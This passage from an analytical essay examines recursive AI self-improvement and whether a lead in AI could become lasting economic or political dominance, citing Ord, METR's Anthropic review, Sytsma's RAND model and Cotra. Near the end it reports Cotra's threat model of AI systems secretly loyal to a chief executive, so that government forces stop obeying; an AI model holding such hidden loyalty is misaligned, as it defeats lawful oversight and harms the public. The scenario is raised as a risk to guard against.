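For capability to reach infinity in finite time, the loop must complete infinitely many trips, so the generation time, which is how long each trip takes, must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first trip takes two years and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into four years. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, and only finitely many fit into any given period. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity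 at a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, so even enormous gains per trip can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but improving a model's pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Fast improvement loops, such as rewriting software, contribute only a small part of what a better model needs.

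If there is a shortest possible generation time, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. Suppose each generation improves capability by 20 per cent. While a generation takes a year, capability grows by 20 per cent a year. As AI takes over more of the work and a generation shortens to a month, growth rises to about ninefold a year, and k is above 1 during the rise. Once generations can't get any shorter, capability keeps growing at that rate, with a k of 1, until it nears some ceiling and levels off.

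Burtsev finds a similar limit. If R is 1.2 and the loop takes half a year, the extra progress from an improvement grows by at most about 44 per cent a year, however much money the developer adds.

Ord doesn't find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped speeding it up further, each year would still bring a decade of progress. His results also mean that a calibration like that of Cunningham and colleagues can't settle whether an explosion will come. A k above 1 over today's range of capability is some evidence that it will, but k may change before then, and a k below 1 today doesn't rule out a later explosion.

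### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

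The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Later that month, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* against the common belief that self-improving AI will bring a sudden takeoff. In November, METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham and one of his co-authors, released more direct evidence on Anthropic's progress. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible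 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this partly on the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than any it had released. The scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025.

METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

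In August, Anthropic had said that it didn't believe its AI had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. This may be compatible with METR's finding, though the two seem to conflict. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra progress, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than double. METR's range extends well below and well above double.

The public can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, and that it appeared shortly before a share offering in which the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But Anthropic had promised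 to strengthen its security and monitoring by the time its AI doubled the pace of research, so a high estimate brought it closer to costly obligations.

The doubling is easier to believe than the explanation for it, but it applies only to tasks that are easy to measure, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect an acceleration to appear first. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, a Turkish news report, says METR found that AI was not yet making a large autonomous contribution to the critical stages of training. Informal surveys of Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of up to twelvefold, but METR considered this evidence inconclusive. If the typical gain were that large, research productivity per ECI point could be near the threshold.

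Even a genuine doubling doesn't show that k is above 1. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.5 per cent, after allowing for rising difficulty. That 0.5 per cent leads to a further 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. So as long as staff and computing power keep growing, a k of only 0.5 can eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress. Making it 3.4 times as fast, as in the example of overall progress, would take a k of about 0.7. In both cases progress settles at a faster pace instead of accelerating forever.

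If k were above 1, the scores would keep bending upwards, provided METR plots them on a scale where steady percentage growth is a straight line. One bend followed by a straight line looks more like a one-time increase in the growth rate. But a year's worth of models is too few to distinguish the two, especially as Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

Other developers have described something similar. The blog post *2027* (The Random Archivist, November 2026) quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI had classed a new model as highly capable of AI self-improvement. Both are companies' accounts of themselves, and neither gives the strength of the feedback loop.

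Forecasters did not expect a large acceleration this soon. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. METR's best guess for the acceleration at Anthropic is less than a tripling and covers only one company, but it came more than two years before the forecasters' deadline.

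## Can a lead in AI become lasting dominance?

If AI research speeds up at one company or in one country, its rivals' research may speed up too. Progress measured inside a single company therefore can't show whether the leader is pulling ahead.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled the gap directly for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and in both, AI can do any work that people can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. An economic advantage is a weaker condition, since a bloc can be far richer than its rival without being able or willing to coerce it.

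### Three gaps that feed one another

| Gap | What widens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how capable each bloc's AI is | Learning from AI in use; AI that improves AI | Copying, and the follower's own research |
| Deployment: how much work AI does in each economy | Better technology, which makes AI worth using for more tasks | Saturated markets, imitation, a shortage of hardware |
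| Hardware: how much AI each bloc can run | Higher income, which pays for chips and data centres | The follower's own building, and new suppliers |

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Parity is 0, a twofold lead is 0.69 and a tenfold lead is 2.3. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages push all three gaps wider. Once those advantages have faded, and as long as hardware is ample, the gaps follow three equations:

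dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = λ₂D + ρT

dH/dt = λ₃H + μY

T, D and H are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Y is the gap in income. Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. If λ is −0.15 and nothing else acts on the gap, the gap halves in under five years. The other three letters are the links between gaps: β is learning from use, ρ is the effect of better technology on deployment, and μ is the effect of income on hardware. When investors respond quickly to higher productivity, Y is T + D.

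Hardware becomes scarce, in the model's sense, when the leader is further ahead in deployment than in hardware. The leader then can't run all the AI it wants to, and it learns only from what it runs. H replaces D in the first equation and in Y, and the shortage pulls the deployment gap back towards the hardware gap.

With ample hardware, the gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and

λ₁λ₂ > βρ

On the right is the loop in which better technology leads to more deployment and more deployment to better technology. It has to be weaker than the forces that close the two gaps. With scarce hardware, the loop runs through income instead: better technology brings in money, the money buys hardware, and the hardware allows more learning. The main condition for the gaps to close becomes

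λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

Sytsma's appendix adds that λ₁ + λ₃ + μ must be negative, and that the shortage must restrain deployment more strongly than the deployment gap reinforces itself. The last requirement always holds when λ₂ is negative.

### A gap that hardly moves

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", has moderate values for every parameter. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

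With ample hardware, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the condition fails and the gaps eventually grow by about 13 per cent a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the lead. A 1.5-fold lead becomes 2.25-fold after five years, fivefold after ten and 26-fold after sixteen.

With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. This time the condition holds, and so do the two extra requirements. But the margin is so small that the gap takes about 32 years to halve, and someone watching for a decade or two would see little change in the lead.

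Hardware cannot stay ample in this case, because if the gaps kept growing, the lead in deployment would soon exceed the lead in hardware, and hardware would begin to restrain the leader. A leader that starts with much more hardware can delay this. Parrack, in an October 2026 article for Forethought, puts America's lead over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. Suppose a leader has that much more hardware but is only 28 per cent ahead in technology and in deployment, and that the stable-gap values apply. Hardware doesn't restrain it for about eight years. Its lead in income grows from 1.6-fold to about 4.7-fold over roughly a decade, then shrinks very slowly. A lead can therefore last for decades even when every condition for convergence is eventually met.

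### What 4,000 simulations can tell

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment.

In about 21 per cent of runs the gaps closed. In 51 per cent the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The remaining 28 per cent counted as diverging, but in these runs the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A follower that far behind would still have plenty of options, so calling this a decisive economic advantage stretches the definition.

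Longer head starts widened the gaps but hardly changed how often they closed. With fast investment, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent did after a two-year one, while the share that converged stayed between 20 and 22 per cent. Slow investment mostly delayed the divergence.

In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in technology widened itself (technology's self-feedback, λ₁, was positive). In almost all the others, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs reached that gap through the loop between technology and deployment alone, because hardware usually ran short first.

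These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show how likely each outcome is in reality. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5 per cent of runs. Within his ranges for the other parameters, a positive λ₁ always breaks the conditions for convergence, so well over half of the runs had to diverge.

The results depend heavily on whether λ₁ is positive, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them, roughly 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing technology a one in ten chance would put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent found across all runs.

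The top of the range for λ₁ also looks too high. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, and assumes that an eighth of the extra progress remains as a lasting gap. This gives about 0.5 a year, with the gap measured as the natural logarithm of the leader's advantage. But that figure is already the speed at which the gap widens, and the model multiplies it by the size of the gap. The two calculations agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader is 2.7 times ahead, and they diverge quickly beyond that. A gap that widens by a steady 0.5 a year reaches 5 after ten years, a 148-fold lead, while one that starts at 0.5 and grows in proportion to its size at a rate of 0.5 a year reaches 74, a lead with more than 30 digits.

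The growth law gives another way to estimate λ₁. If two parties have the same staff and computing power and neither copies the other, a small gap feeds back on itself at (k − 1) times their growth rate. A k of 0.6, as in the 9 per cent calibration of AI research, and algorithms that improve threefold each year would make λ₁ about −0.44, below the bottom of Sytsma's range. For λ₁ to reach 0.5, k would have to be about 1.45. Algorithms are only one part of what he means by technology, so this estimate doesn't replace his range, but it suggests negative values deserve more weight than he gave them.

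Sytsma also holds every λ constant however wide the gap becomes. He notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. That assumption seems more realistic, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy.

### Acting once the gap is fivefold

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and replayed them from the moment the leader's income was five times the follower's, this time with the follower trying to stop the leader. Under "full-stack denial", the follower cuts the leader off from chips and supplies and slows its research. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20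 years.

| Policy | Technology reinforces itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | Under 1% | 10–19% |

When technology reinforced itself, even strong denial usually gained little more than a year. Starting denial earlier raised its success rate to about a quarter. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength.

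This result depends partly on how strong he assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, and since the positive values run up to 0.5, only the lowest eighth of them turn negative. A policy that reduced the leader's research further would do better, but the model gives no basis for estimating how large a reduction a real policy could achieve.

The 93 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, and it comes from only about 80 runs. The runs assume that the policies cost the follower nothing and that it can impose them however poor it has become. In practice, a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income could block the rival's supply of chips only if it controlled something the rival couldn't replace, such as a machine that nobody else makes.

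### Why cheap models might catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that money buys less and less advantage in AI, according to a summary in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). They compare a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each new model. Better chips and algorithms help both. The leader's model is soon much better, but the difference later shrinks.

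A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the error that training can still remove falls by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.05, chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that chips double in performance per dollar every two years and that better algorithms double the value of computing power every eight months. Both developers then get four times as much effective computing power per dollar each year.

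| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's error | Leader's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | $605,000 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| 15 | $221 billion | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| 20 | $134 trillion | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 3.6 |

The difference peaks after about ten years, when the leader spends roughly half a billion dollars on a model. Gundlach and colleagues similarly suggest that huge training budgets may already have produced their biggest advantages. By year 20 the leader's budget would exceed the world's yearly output, so its growth would have to slow well before then, and the difference would close sooner.

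The argument depends on better algorithms reaching everyone. If the leader kept its algorithms secret and the meek developer gained only from better chips, the difference in this example would peak about seven years later, at 0.64 instead of 0.24. Diffusion therefore matters as much here as in Sytsma's model.

The difference between the two models' errors may also not be the right thing to measure. The ratio of the errors, shown in the last column of the table, keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues expect users to find it harder and harder to tell the two models apart. That is likely for short answers, but on long tasks errors accumulate. An agent that goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps finishes a 500-step task without a mistake 0.7 per cent of the time, while one that goes wrong on 0.5 per cent of steps does so 8 per cent of the time, about twelve times as often.

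Small differences can also decide contests. Under the same exponent, ten times the computing power makes a model about 12 per cent better. If the chance of winning were proportional to quality, the better model would win 53 per cent of the time. For it to win 91 per cent of the time, the decisiveness of quality, m, would have to be 20. Few contests are that sensitive, but some might be, such as automated trading in which the faster bidder takes the whole profit. Gundlach and colleagues accept that rivals in competitive games might keep diverging as their computing power grows, at least until play is nearly perfect. They are also unsure whether their model still applies when AI systems learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people.

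They expect falling returns to computing power used for both training and running a model, at least under current conditions. More recent evidence complicates that. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that some new models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training, whereas early reasoning models stopped improving at about the amount they had trained with. A rich developer could then spend heavily on one important problem, such as finding a better training algorithm. The meek developer might match the leader's everyday answers but still be slower to solve such problems.

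### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might achieve dominance through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Forethought's version of this argument assumes AI and robots that can do all work. Output can then pay for more labour, which produces more output, so growth keeps accelerating. If k is above 1, the largest economy outgrows the others.

Trade changes which economy counts as the largest. Suppose growth rates are proportional to size (k = 2), and the United States, with a quarter of world output, stops trading with other countries. If those countries trade freely with each other, they grow as one economy three times the size of the United States. By the time they have grown tenfold, the United States has grown by 43 per cent, and its share of world output has fallen below 5 per cent. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country or bloc therefore needs to start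 with more than half of world output.

Forethought thinks the United States could become dominant through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could dominate without a new industrial revolution if they were willing to exclude other countries and stayed united.

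But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised steps in many countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. Forethought argues that a dominant country could accept this, since it would keep its share of world output and soon make up the loss. That assumes every country loses the same proportion. If a country with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, both sides would end up the same size. The dominant country would do better to withdraw gradually, or to threaten to withdraw unless it gets favourable terms.

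Copying by rivals is a more serious obstacle, and it is hard to prevent when they can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI companies competing for customers would sell their systems to German manufacturers, for example, who would build the new machines in Germany. To stop this, the US government would need a large, coordinated effort that would hurt its own companies and allies. Forethought considers such an effort most likely from a group that had seized power, or from an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

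Fear could also stop such a bloc from forming, since 26 of 51 equal members could go on to outgrow the other 25, and any member might worry about being among the 25. Forethought doesn't consider this objection decisive, because a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

### How far ahead the leaders are

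None of this has happened yet, and AI developers have so far held only short leads over one another. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. The OECD says the market for foundation models has been dynamic over the past three years, but sees lasting risks to competition elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Parrack estimates that America leads China in AI research by a few months, and warns that China could erase much of that lead almost overnight by copying or stealing American models and methods.

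The lead in computing power is harder to steal. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. Computing power therefore has diminishing returns for research, whose speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The number of AI workers a country can run rises more nearly in proportion to its chips. Even if China matched America's models, America could run about nine times as many AI workers.

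This record fits Gundlach and colleagues' argument better than it fits a positive λ₁, but it comes from a period when people still did most AI research. Cotra argues that the same lag in months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research. If capability triples every year, a company with a three-month lead is about 1.3 times as capable as the second company. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at three months, the leader would be about 16 times as capable.

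The follower's lag could lengthen if the leader kept its best AI to itself, because only the leader would benefit from it. The lag could also shorten, because followers would have AI to help them copy. But if the follower travels the same path three months behind, it will catch up within three months once the leader's fast progress slows. For the lead to last, the leader has to use those months to acquire something that rivals can't copy.

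### Making a temporary lead permanent

Accumulating physical capital is one way a lead in AI could become lasting dominance. Forethought considers how a single company might outgrow the world after gaining a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The company would need more than half of the world's productive capital before its monopoly ended, and everyone else owns about $400 trillion of it. If the company first acquired $1 trillion in factories and robots that could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

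The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the company's capital doubles. Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI reached human level, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. It now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company's software might have improved rapidly first, but it still considers success unlikely. A company does have an advantage over a country, because it can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up.

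A country might also make its lead last by claiming territory, and there is more of it in space than on Earth. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the rest is available only in space. Suppose a lead in technology has given a country 90 per cent of world output. Its rivals may eventually learn everything it knows, but if it has already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, it can keep that share.

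Jordan Stone, in another Forethought article from October 2026, examined whether the first country to industrialise space could keep the others out. It could take the best orbits and sites on the Moon, but this would add perhaps 5 to 7 per cent to a rival's costs, which would hardly stop a determined one. It could also shoot down rivals' rockets as they launched. Stone estimates that a system to attempt this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, which the United States could afford. But rivals could launch many rockets at once, destroy the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. Stone wrote the article out of concern about permanent dominance, but gives an 85 per cent chance that growth in space produces a large lead from which followers could still recover, and a 5 per cent chance that shutting rivals out produces a decisive one. There is little evidence to test these judgements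 against.

### Governments as a check on companies

An AI company, unlike a country, operates under a government that can stop it without building better AI. The government can seize the company's data centres, cut off their electricity or arrest its executives, as long as police and soldiers follow orders.

*The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts the more than $109 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2024 with the roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government spent on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. This gap suggests that companies understand the technology better than the officials who oversee them. It doesn't show that the companies are more powerful, because a state's power over a company comes mainly from law and force.

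In practice, officials have restrained companies without clear rules for doing so. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because it feared the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. The White House had no specific legal power to forbid this, and Anthropic could in theory have refused, though refusing might have worsened an already poor relationship. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the Pentagon's response as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. These cases show that the American government can put heavy pressure on a leading developer, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop one that had decided to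 defy it.

Cotra worries that this check could disappear. If criminals and foreign armies use advanced AI, the police and the military will need AI to defend against them. If one company's systems became far better than all others, the state might have to rely on that company for protection against the company itself. If those systems were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the government's own forces might not obey its orders. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

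Much depends on whether officials notice in time. A government that acts while it still commands its own forces can take over a company, even if the company's AI is much better than the government's. Linch, in a comment on Cotra's essay, considers partial or full nationalisation more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would end the company's independence, but its lead would pass to whoever controlled the government.

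One way to protect the check is to keep several companies at the same level, so that no government depends on one of them. Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety work, and that the balance would be hard to engineer. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. This would also reduce the leader's advantage, because rivals could buy access to its best model and train their own models on its answers. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against anyone secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules.
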